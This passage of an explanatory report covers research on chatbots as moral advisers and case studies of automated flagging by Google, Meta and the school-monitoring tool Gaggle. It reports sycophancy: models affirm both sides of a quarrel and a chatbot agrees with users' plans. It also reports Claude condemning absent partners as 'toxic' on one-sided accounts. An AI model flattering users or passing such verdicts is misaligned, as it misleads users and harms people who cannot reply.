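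A separate problem is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users because they seem to want agreement. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models opposing accounts of conflicts from the same Reddit forum. The models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases, according to van Nuenen and Sachdeva. If two partners each described their argument to the same chatbot, it might tell both that they were right.

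The two problems need different remedies. A model that flatters needs training to disagree, while one that lacks facts should ask for them, as ClarifyDelphi did, or give a conditional answer such as "if she had already told you about the debt, you were wrong to bring it up". The user can reply, but only from one side of the quarrel, so some questions will remain open until the user talks to the other person.

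The persuasion results suggest that chatbots don't simply agree with whoever is writing. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line in which the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points. Adding that other people had criticised the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. The models seem to have treated self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. People often do the same, but a user who worries about having done wrong may therefore get a harsher verdict than a more relaxed user who did the same thing.

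### How often users treat a chatbot as a moral arbiter

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which users hand over their judgement to a chatbot. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise common patterns.

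One of their categories covers users who delegate moral judgements. A case is moderate if the user regularly relies on the chatbot to say what is right or wrong, and severe if the user does so systematically, with statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. If a service had 100 million conversations a day, the number Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, at least 10,000 of them would be severe cases.

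These figures leave out some people who ask for a moral verdict, such as a person who asks once whether they were rude and then makes up their own mind. The ratings are also approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

Among 7,883 moderate and severe cases, the most common subject was someone in the user's life, such as a partner or relative. Users asked questions like "am I wrong" and rarely challenged the answer. In some conversations, Claude had heard only the user's account but still called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. The person it judged could not reply and probably never knew about the conversation, much like someone a platform has wrongly flagged.

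Sharma and colleagues did not check whether these verdicts were correct, and an abusive partner may deserve the description. They found no conversation in which a user clearly regretted accepting a moral judgement from Claude, but they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Experiments give better evidence of how such advice affects people.

In a separate set of chats that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe delegation of moral judgement received more approval than average. Developers use ratings like these to train chatbots, so a model may learn to give confident verdicts on absent people. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores possible replies during training and was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply that made the moral judgement for the user.

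## Experiments on people who receive moral advice from a machine

Researchers can test how moral advice affects people by randomly assigning them different advice and comparing the results. These experiments measure how much people say they trust the adviser, whether the advice changes their judgement of a case, and whether it changes their behaviour, such as how much money they give away. These three things need to be measured separately because people can distrust a machine and still follow its advice, or rate the advice highly without changing what they do.

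In many of these experiments, the researchers chose at random which side the advice supported, so the results show how readily people defer to advice but not whether the advice was good.

### Advice from an algorithm that imitates criminals

In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) asked Americans to imagine a conflict between friendship and duty. In one version, a recruiter must choose between a friend and a stranger who is better suited to the job. In another, a prosecutor must choose which of two suspicious firms to raid, one of them run by a friend. In a third, a health official has one place to fill on a kidney waiting list. Participants read that an adviser considered it either acceptable or unacceptable to favour the friend, then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they would favour the stranger.

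The researchers ran three studies and analysed data from 1,593 people who had answered a comprehension question correctly. In the first study (633 people), the adviser was described as either an impartial person or an algorithm that imitated impartial people. In the second (309 people), participants read that nobody knew how the algorithm arrived at its advice. In the third (651 people), the adviser was described as either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals.

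The table counts a rating below 50 as a decision for the friend.

| Adviser | Favoured the friend when advised against it | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable | Shift on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% | 16.0 |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 20% | 34% | 12.8 |
| Algorithm with unknown basis | 21% | 32% | 11.0 |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% | 1.6 |
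| Algorithm imitating criminals | 15% | 36% | 17.5 |

People ignored the criminal's advice, but the algorithm that imitated criminals influenced them about as much as the impartial person did. The four advisers that had an effect produced shifts of 0.35 to 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. A majority favoured the stranger whatever the advice, so most participants did not simply obey.

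The warning about the algorithm's origins therefore did not protect participants. Krügel and colleagues suggest that participants who knew nothing about an algorithm may have assumed it was trustworthy because its stated purpose was to give ethical advice. The same assumption might explain the results of the third study, if people supposed someone had checked the algorithm before offering it to a recruiter.

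The researchers did not randomly assign participants to receive advice from the criminal or the algorithm, which weakens the comparison between the two. They recruited the algorithm groups first and the human-adviser groups afterwards, and the human-adviser groups contained many more men. The difference between the criminal and the algorithm remained when the researchers adjusted for sex, age and attitudes to AI.

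### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

The algorithms in those studies were fictional. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used real answers. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers on each side.

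Each participant read one answer and then judged one of two runaway-trolley dilemmas, both of which researchers had also put to Delphi. The switch dilemma is about diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and the bridge dilemma is about pushing a large stranger in front of it to save the five. The researchers told half the participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, which they described as an AI-powered chatbot, and told the rest that it came from an unnamed "moral advisor". Combining two dilemmas, two sources and six answers gave 24 conditions.

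In the bridge dilemma, 63% of people approved of pushing the stranger if ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25% if it had argued against it. When the advice was attributed to the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. In both cases, the advice determined the majority view. Advice also changed judgements in the switch dilemma, whichever source participants believed it came from.

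Krügel and colleagues conclude that knowing the adviser is a chatbot doesn't protect people from its influence. Their results clearly support this for the switch dilemma, where it made no detectable difference whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. In the bridge dilemma, the advice moved approval by 38 percentage points when attributed to ChatGPT and by 55 when attributed to the moral adviser. That difference only just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.054), so the ChatGPT label may have weakened the advice somewhat.

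The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only 767, or 41%. They excluded everyone who could not afterwards identify both the adviser and the side it had taken. Many of those people had probably skimmed the advice, and including them would presumably have reduced the average effect. The results apply better to people who ask a chatbot a question and read the answer than to people who come across its advice by chance.

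### How far people underestimated the influence

After the ChatGPT experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Only 67% thought the same was true of the other participants, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Similarly, in the 2022 studies, 21% to 26% of people said they would have judged differently without advice, while 51% to 60% believed that most other participants would have.

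Krügel and colleagues take this as evidence that people underestimate how much advice affects them, but the 80% figure alone doesn't prove it. If 44% of people would approve of pushing the stranger without advice, then ChatGPT's advice raised approval by 19 points in one group and lowered it by 19 in the other. Only about 19% of people need to have changed their minds to produce those shifts, and 20% said they would have judged differently without the advice. In the 2022 studies, the share of people who admitted an influence was larger than the share whose decisions must have changed.

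The researchers' other test is more convincing. They worked out what each person claimed they would have decided without advice and compared these claims between groups. If people could accurately discount the advice, the claims should have been the same whichever side the advice favoured, but they differed in both dilemmas and for both sources. About as many people admitted being influenced as actually were, but evidently many of those who had changed their minds did not admit it.

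None of these studies included a group that received no advice, so the researchers could not measure the true size of the influence on each side. A person reviewing their own decision has the same difficulty, because they can't know what they would have thought without the machine.

### Whether reasons make advice more persuasive

Chatbots can give reasons for their verdicts, which might explain their influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, using the bridge dilemma with 1,269 people. They reused one ChatGPT answer in favour of pushing the stranger and one against. Half the participants read the full answer and half read only its recommendation. As before, the researchers attributed the text to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The table gives the share who approved of pushing the stranger.

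| Adviser | Reasons included | Advised against pushing | Advised to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 27% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | No | 23% | 77% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 18% | 75% |
| Moral adviser | No | 19% | 78% |

Adding reasons to the advice made no significant difference to whether participants followed it, for either adviser. Participants did rate ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with reasons (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without (3.29).

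Krügel and colleagues argue that dilemmas are uncomfortable, so people welcome any advice that settles them and find a justification afterwards. Their evidence is that, among people who followed the reasoned advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority than those who believed it came from a moral adviser (2.79 against 3.19), but rated the identical text as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers think people compensated for the chatbot's lack of authority by persuading themselves that its advice was sound. People may instead have expected little of a chatbot and given it extra credit for a sensible paragraph. Participants rated the advice only after making their judgement, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

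A later experiment found that reasons did matter. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic method in which a participant answers after hearing a group of actors give wrong answers. The 165 Russian participants judged 18 moral dilemmas. One group answered alone, and another joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups heard answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI, but a researcher was playing recordings of a robotic voice. For one of these groups, the voice added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right.

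The researchers scored how far each person's answers were from the scripted ones, so a lower score means more conformity. The average score was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. Adding reasons increased agreement with the AI by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. Conformity to the AI with reasons did not differ significantly from conformity to the human majority.

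These figures need some caution because the paper also describes the reference answers as coming from the group that judged alone. If so, a low score would mean resistance instead of conformity. The interviews support the researchers' interpretation, because people whose AI gave no reasons tended to dismiss it as undertrained. The published comparisons also leave out the group that judged alone, so they don't show whether an AI that gave no reasons influenced anyone.

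Participants in the human group often agreed aloud but disagreed in private. Of their spoken answers, 56% differed from what they wrote on a form, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI changed people's real opinions. The result at least rules out this kind of pretence with the AI, but people wrote their answers straight after speaking, so it does not show how long the opinions lasted.

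Differences in design could explain why this experiment's results differ from those of the 2025 one. Krügel and colleagues' participants judged a single dilemma, and ChatGPT's advice moved approval by 54 points even without reasons, which left little room for reasons to add to the effect. The Russian participants heard from the same adviser 18 times. People can take one unexplained answer for a considered opinion and still suspect a faulty machine after a series of strange ones. Participants who heard reasons instead credited the AI with knowledge of ethics. Reasons may matter mainly because they stop people from dismissing an adviser that keeps contradicting them.

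Most people think it is wrong to push the stranger, yet 77% approved of it after ChatGPT recommended it without reasons, so strange advice alone can't explain the difference. The experiments also took place in different countries, and one used written advice while the other used a voice that seemed to be taking part in the same task. A direct test would vary the number of dilemmas and whether the advice includes reasons within one experiment.

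### Distrusted advisers that people still follow

When asked directly, many people say they distrust moral advice from machines. Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 people, which they summarise in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. Participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, such as accepting harm to some people for the greater good or putting many strangers ahead of a few people close to home. They expected machines to give such advice more often than humans would. Even participants who agreed with a machine's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a person.

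This is strong evidence about attitudes because the sample is larger than in any of the experiments on influence, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military dilemmas, found similar attitudes. One participant wrote of the robot adviser, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths, rather than crediting its judgement. These explanations are weak evidence that the robot didn't influence them, because people in the ChatGPT experiment were poor at identifying how advice had affected them.

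People can distrust a machine's moral advice and still be influenced by it. Participants in the 2025 study by Krügel and colleagues gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the human adviser (2.28 against 2.91 out of 6) but followed both about equally. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) compared human and AI experts that either advised on an ethical decision or made it themselves. Participants considered the human expert more morally trustworthy and the AI more capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. They also held the AI less responsible than the human and assigned some responsibility to the people who programmed and sold it.

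Confidence in a machine's competence may outweigh doubts about its morals, especially when a decision depends partly on facts. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied simulated decisions to launch a strike. Participants identified enemies and civilians and decided whether to use force, and an AI then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decisions. The advice contained no information, so following it could help only by luck. The task tested deference both on identifying the people in a picture and on judging whether killing them was right, and people may defer more readily on identification.

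In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found that AI and human moral advice were about equally persuasive. How helpful people found the advice predicted whether they revised an earlier decision.

Distrust may still have an effect that these experiments can't detect, because they showed the advice to every participant. In ordinary life, people first decide whom to ask, and most participants in the Wharton study preferred a human adviser before they had read any advice. Someone who distrusts chatbots might never consult one, and so wouldn't be influenced by its advice. Myers and Everett's results are relevant to that choice of adviser, while Krügel and colleagues' results concern people who have already read the answer.

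### A donation with real money

The judgements so far concerned imaginary cases or had no consequences. In November 2026, Maier, Wong and colleagues tested a decision with money at stake (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026). Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision, and told everyone truthfully what kind of adviser they had. The final sample was 572 people, about a quarter of whom acted as advisers.

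People rated the chatbot as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by 0.91 to 0.98 standard deviations. But average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

The trust ratings contradict Myers and Everett's, but the two studies made different comparisons. Here the human advisers were other paid participants, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the chatbot wrote 525 and gave more facts and reasons. That difference may largely explain the ratings. People can distrust machines in general and still prefer a helpful chatbot to a stranger who types two or three sentences.

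The advice helps to explain why behaviour did not change. When advisers named an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the researchers asked the same model directly for a donation decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tests, but in conversation it adapted to the user. The researchers classed 87% of the chatbot's conversations as affirming the user's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers' conversations, and the chatbot never openly challenged a plan.

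This result is therefore compatible with those of Krügel and colleagues, who gave participants advice that firmly took one side. Such advice can change conduct, whereas most participants in this study received support for a plan they already had. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024), in which advice that promoted dishonesty made people more dishonest whether a person or an AI had written it. They also cite a 2026 study of economic games by Babin and Chauhan, in which human advice led to more generous behaviour than AI advice did.

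The evidence that the chatbot had no effect on donations is also uneven. The data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about five to one when the researchers compared the chatbot with human advisers, but only by 2.4 to one when they compared it with no advice. A modest reduction in generosity remains possible.

### How long the influence lasts

A change in someone's answer on a questionnaire may disappear within minutes. Three studies from 2026 retested people later, and their results differ on whether the change lasts.

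In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). The participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and the other four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

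Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, wrongness ratings in the leniency condition fell from 7.48 before the chat to 6.98 straight after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 people whom the chatbot had also pushed towards strictness, ratings in that condition rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Average ratings after the neutral chats barely changed. Judgements about punishment were less affected, and an overall shift seen immediately after the chats had disappeared two weeks later, so people who came to see an act as less wrong didn't reliably want a lighter penalty.

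The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time, so the drift could be mistaken for persuasion. The neutral chats only partly control for this, because their average combines high and low ratings that could drift in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled the drift out. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, since they rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, but people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

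In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a ban on harming an innocent person, and the other from overall consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

The researchers scored each person's attachment to rules and to consequences separately. In ten dilemmas, a harmful act produces a better outcome, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the harm isn't worth it, so both principles reject the act. The standard formulas are:

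U = P(reject | harm not worth it) − P(reject | harm worth it)

D = P(reject | harm worth it) / (1 − U)

U measures how strongly consequences influence a person's judgements, and D measures how strongly rules do. Someone who rejects 90% of the pointless harms and 60% of the worthwhile ones has a U of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and a D of 0.60 / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.86.

Each chatbot increased the inclination it argued for and left the other unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are substantial, but 34 of the 160 people recruited dropped out. Everyone also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the chatbot's answers instead of adopting its principles.

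A second study, with 274 Americans, tested whether the chatbots also influenced views on subjects they had not been set up to discuss. Participants rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions. People who talked to the rule-based chatbot became more attached to rules, and this change was associated with lower support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on rules hesitate to approve any new policy that might violate one. Their statistical model assumes that the change in moral inclination caused the change in policy views, and they measured those views in the same session as the chats.

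Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) report the contrary result in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Before writing their advice on one dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. A questionnaire then measured how much participants valued personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as caring for others.

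The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal goals by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the fixed text. The difference had almost vanished by the next task, which involved a new dilemma and no AI. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, which again suggests that stated trust is a poor guide to influence.

In the two experiments with lasting effects, a chatbot argued for a position and people later judged the same cases they had discussed. Rahman and colleagues instead used chatbots that took no side, and measured general values after a new case. Advice may lastingly change someone's opinion of a particular act without changing their wider values. That would still matter to a person whom a chatbot has called "toxic", since the user's opinion of them is the kind that seems to last.

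### From asking for advice to letting a machine act

People become more cautious when the machine would do more than advise. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in the US and UK read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers had used a questionnaire to identify which values each participant put first. One adviser recommended the option those values favoured and gave matching reasons, another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

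When choosing whom to ask about a similar dilemma, people picked the last adviser in 40% of cases, the one that matched on both counts in 31%, and the one that matched only on the decision in 29%. They may have wanted an alternative that still took their concerns seriously. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some participants may simply have agreed with the adviser they chose.

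Participants then considered new tasks, and this time they could reject all three advisers. They did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message for them to check, and 38% about who should act on their behalf. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both questions covered the same six tasks, while the drafting question used different ones.

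The increase shows that people distinguish between advice and delegation, but they were still willing to let an adviser act in 62% of choices. They refused only slightly more often when the task affected other people, such as screening job applicants or moderating a forum (40%), than when it concerned their own affairs, such as an apology (37%). People with stronger value priorities refused more often to let an AI advise them or write a draft, but they were not significantly more likely to refuse to let it act.

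The choices were hypothetical, and participants had not seen how any adviser would handle the new tasks. The preference for an adviser that shared their reasons also disappeared at this stage. Among people willing to let an AI act, each of the three advisers received about a third of the choices.

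## Families and students reported after an automatic flag

In the advice experiments, the person who read the verdict also made the decision. But an automatic flag goes to someone other than the person it concerns, and that person may find out only when their account is closed or a police officer arrives.

In 2021 Google reported two American fathers to the authorities over photographs they had taken for a doctor. In 2023 police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over a joke in a school group chat. Google's software scans for sexual images of children, and school monitoring software scans for signs of particular dangers, such as self-harm, bullying and violence. Neither judges right and wrong in general, but both tasks still depend on context, because a medical photograph can resemble an abusive one and a joke can resemble a threat.

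### Known images and new ones

Google finds child sexual abuse images in two ways, according to *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022). One is hash matching, which turns each image into a digital signature, called a hash, and looks for it in a database of hashes from known abuse images. PhotoDNA, a matching tool Microsoft released in 2009, works even if someone has slightly altered the image. About 90% of the imagery Google reports matches known material.

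With hash matching, a person has already decided that the original image shows abuse, and the software only has to recognise copies of it. Hash matching can't find images that nobody has reported before. To find those, Google introduced a classifier in 2018 that estimates whether a new image resembles confirmed abuse. Its training data also included harmless pictures, so that it would not flag a photograph of a child in the bath. The classifier can lead police to a child who is currently being abused, but it can also mistake a family photograph for abuse. A Google employee checks each new image before the company reports it.

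Matching has limits too. The digital rights group EFF, which opposes this kind of scanning, cites LinkedIn figures for the second half of 2021. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to European authorities after finding matches with known material, but manual review confirmed only 31. The numbers are small, though, and Jasper writes that Google itself checks every hash before using it.

Even a correct match doesn't show why someone sent the image. Facebook's data scientists studied 150 accounts that the company had reported and found no malicious intent in about three quarters of them. Some people had shared an image out of outrage or as a tasteless joke, and others were teenagers in a relationship who had exchanged pictures of themselves.

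### The fathers' photographs

The New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identified the two fathers only as Mark and Cassio. Their sons had genital infections, and both men took photographs with Android phones that automatically saved copies to Google's servers. New photographs can't match a database of old ones, so the flag came from the classifier.

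| Date | Mark, San Francisco | Cassio, Houston |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Took photographs, which a nurse asked the family to send to a doctor. Two days later Google disabled his account. He appealed, and Google refused within days. Police searched his Google data. | Took photographs at a paediatrician's request and sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. Google disabled his account. |
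| Autumn 2021 | | A detective called him in. He showed his messages with the paediatrician, and police quickly cleared him. |
| December 2021 onwards | Received a police letter and learned that the investigator had found no crime. He appealed again with the police report, and Google refused. | |
| 2022 | Google told him it was deleting the account permanently. | Google's customer support told him that sending the pictures had broken the chat service's rules. |

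The classifier received close-up pictures of a child's genitals. The Times reporter, who saw Mark's photographs, thought the decision to flag them was understandable. The photographs were innocent because a nurse had asked for them and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics, but none of this was visible in the images.

Mark had once worked as an engineer on a tool for removing videos, and he expected a human reviewer to clear up the mistake. But under Google's procedure, a reviewer would already have looked at the photographs and agreed with the software. Google's head of child safety operations told the Times that paediatricians had given its reviewers guidance on conditions that medical photographs might show, and that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's. His son's symptoms were swelling and pain. The reviewers had tried to allow for medical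 reasons, but they looked for evidence of them in the photographs, where it was weakest.

Google also searched the rest of Mark's account and found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. This second ambiguous item may have made the first look worse, although a wider search should provide context.

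The police had much more information, because their warrant covered Mark's internet searches, location history, messages, documents, photographs and videos. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address were both with Google and had stopped working when it closed his account. The closure made it harder for Mark to explain himself to the police, and it locked him out of other companies' services that sent security codes to his old number.

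### Why the police findings did not restore the accounts

Google told the Times that it stood by its decisions in both cases. A company's freedom to set stricter rules than the criminal law doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Google's reviewers are supposed to check whether an image meets the federal legal definition of child sexual abuse material. A law professor who studies these crimes told the Times that she agreed with the police that medical images don't meet that definition.

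Reporting a user and closing an account also have different legal bases. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a company must report apparent abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after it has actual knowledge of the facts. Once a reviewer concluded that the photographs were illegal, Google had little choice about reporting them. That duty didn't require Google to keep the accounts closed after police cleared the men.

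Google had little reason to reconsider, because restoring an account could return it to an abuser, while refusing an innocent person would lose it one customer. Mark consulted a lawyer and decided that a lawsuit was not worth the cost of about $7,000. The Times reporter later told the technology blog Pixel Envy that neither father had recovered his account, though one had retrieved some of the data that Google had given to the police.

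The dispute also affects what Google's accuracy claims mean. Jasper describes the company's false positive rate as "incredibly low" without giving a number. Google doesn't accept that it misjudged either father, so a count of the mistakes it admits would exclude both cases.

### Appeals that succeeded after a reporter called

In October 2022 Jasper promised to give users more detailed reasons for suspensions and to let them submit evidence from doctors or the police with an appeal. Two other cases, one that began before this promise and one after, suggest that appeals were unreliable.

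*Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) describes the case of a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. Google refused to reconsider in August 2022. She got her account back after four months, once the Times had contacted the company, but Google didn't tell her that it was working again.

The other case began in September 2023, almost a year after Jasper's promise. A seven-year-old in Australia used his mother's account to upload a video of his bottom, which a classmate had dared him to make. According to a Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald, YouTube's software flagged the video within minutes, an employee confirmed the flag, and Google locked the mother out of her email, documents and photographs. She explained what her son had done, but Google rejected her repeated appeals. Its customer service agents wrote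 that the video broke the rules even if a child had made it innocently. Google restored the account one day after a reporter asked about it.

This time Google had told her that the reason was child exploitation, and it had her explanation. The main problem was now that the agents treated her son's intentions as irrelevant, not that they lacked context. One argument for that approach is that paedophiles collect and share pictures that parents took innocently, as Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several large technology companies, told the Times. This is a good reason to remove such a video from YouTube, but a much weaker reason to lock a mother out of her bank statements and work schedule.

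Google's current help page describes a more graduated response. After finding abuse material, the company may look at surrounding content and then issue a warning, restrict some services or disable the account. Users can appeal twice and add information the second time. The page has no figures on how many appeals succeed.

### Meta's account bans in 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced similar complaints in 2025. Tens of thousands of people said it had banned their accounts by mistake, often after accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. Some had lost family photographs or the accounts they used to run a business, and some feared a visit from the police.

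Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem. TechRound reports that Meta often declined to discuss individual cases but restored several accounts after the BBC raised them. ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* describes a user who won an appeal, lost her page again, and had to appeal a second time.

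Complaints can't show how common these mistakes were, because people who had broken the rules might also protest. The more than 55,000 signatures on a petition aren't a count of mistaken bans either. The restored accounts are better evidence, because Meta reversed those bans. They show that some innocent people lost their accounts, but not how many, or whether software or a human reviewer made each mistake.

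In June 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, issued its first ruling on permanent account bans. The case concerned users who had targeted public figures, but the board's recommendations were broader. MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the board called for a fair appeals process and clear information. At the time, users in Baltimore were still complaining about bans for alleged child exploitation.

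### A joke in a school chat

Thousands of American school districts use software to monitor what students write on school accounts and devices. One of the main products, Gaggle, scans messages and files for signs of danger and alerts school officials. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a case at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee in August 2023.

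A 13-year-old girl was chatting with friends through her school email account when they teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, which she isn't. One asked what she was doing on Thursday, and she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her family's lawsuit alleges that staff at a juvenile detention centre strip-searched her and that her parents couldn't see her for more than 24 hours. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological assessment, and 20 days at an alternative school.

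Unlike in the fathers' case, the missing context was in the same chat, a few lines above the flagged message. Wadhwani (2024) reports in *'You can blame Gov. Bill Lee'* that school administrators cited only the girl's message, and that her mother later obtained the full transcript. An official could have read the rest of the conversation and spoken to the girl in a few minutes.

Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended. He said its purpose was to find warning signs before a problem needed the police, and he wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". That would have been a sensible response, but Tennessee law gave officials a strong reason to call the police instead.

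### How mandatory reporting removes discretion

According to FindLaw's text, current in January 2024, Tennessee's threat law required anyone who knew of a threat of mass violence at a school to report it immediately to the police and the school. Knowingly failing to do so was a misdemeanour, a minor crime. The law defined mass violence as an act that a reasonable person would conclude could kill or seriously injure at least two people. Its text didn't require the threat to be credible.

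From July 2023, schools also had a stricter rule on punishment, under which a student who threatened mass violence faced a year's expulsion. Ballard (2023) told school directors about the rule in *Reminder of New Zero Tolerance Offense*, a few weeks before the girl's arrest. Directors could shorten the expulsion in individual cases, but by then the student had already been reported to the police.

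These rules changed what a reviewer stood to lose. An official who reported a joke faced no penalty, and the harm fell almost entirely on the student. An official who ignored a real threat could be prosecuted and bear responsibility for a tragedy. Under the threshold rule from decision theory, such an official would report a message even if it was very unlikely to be serious.

A second student in the same lawsuit, a 14-year-old boy, was accused of saying he would bring guns to school. He denies saying it. According to the suit, his principal told the family to blame the governor for the law and added, "We don't think of you as a threat." If this account is accurate, the principal, as reviewer, reached the right conclusion but didn't think he could act on it.

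The same thing happened without any software. In January 2025, ProPublica recounted a case in Hamilton County in which a 13-year-old with an intellectual disability told his teacher that the school would blow up if she looked in his backpack. She looked and found a stuffed animal. School officials still reported him, and police handcuffed him and took him to juvenile detention. Better software wouldn't have prevented that arrest, but monitoring gives schools many more remarks to report, including private jokes that no adult would otherwise have read.

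The girl's school board argued in court that the law had required it to suspend her and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. Judge Aleta Trauger replied that this reading "leads to absurdity" and asked whether a student would also have to be punished for threatening to cast a killing spell. In November 2024 she let the case continue, finding it plausible that the board had violated the students' right to due process by suspending them. This was an early ruling on whether the families had a case, and in April 2026 ProPublica reported no final judgment.

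Another family sued a Chattanooga charter school that had reported their 11-year-old autistic son after he answered "yes" when another student asked about shooting up the school. The school paid $100,000 to settle and agreed to train staff in handling threats, ProPublica reported. Other students had reported the boy, so the settlement is weak evidence about the liability of schools that rely on software.

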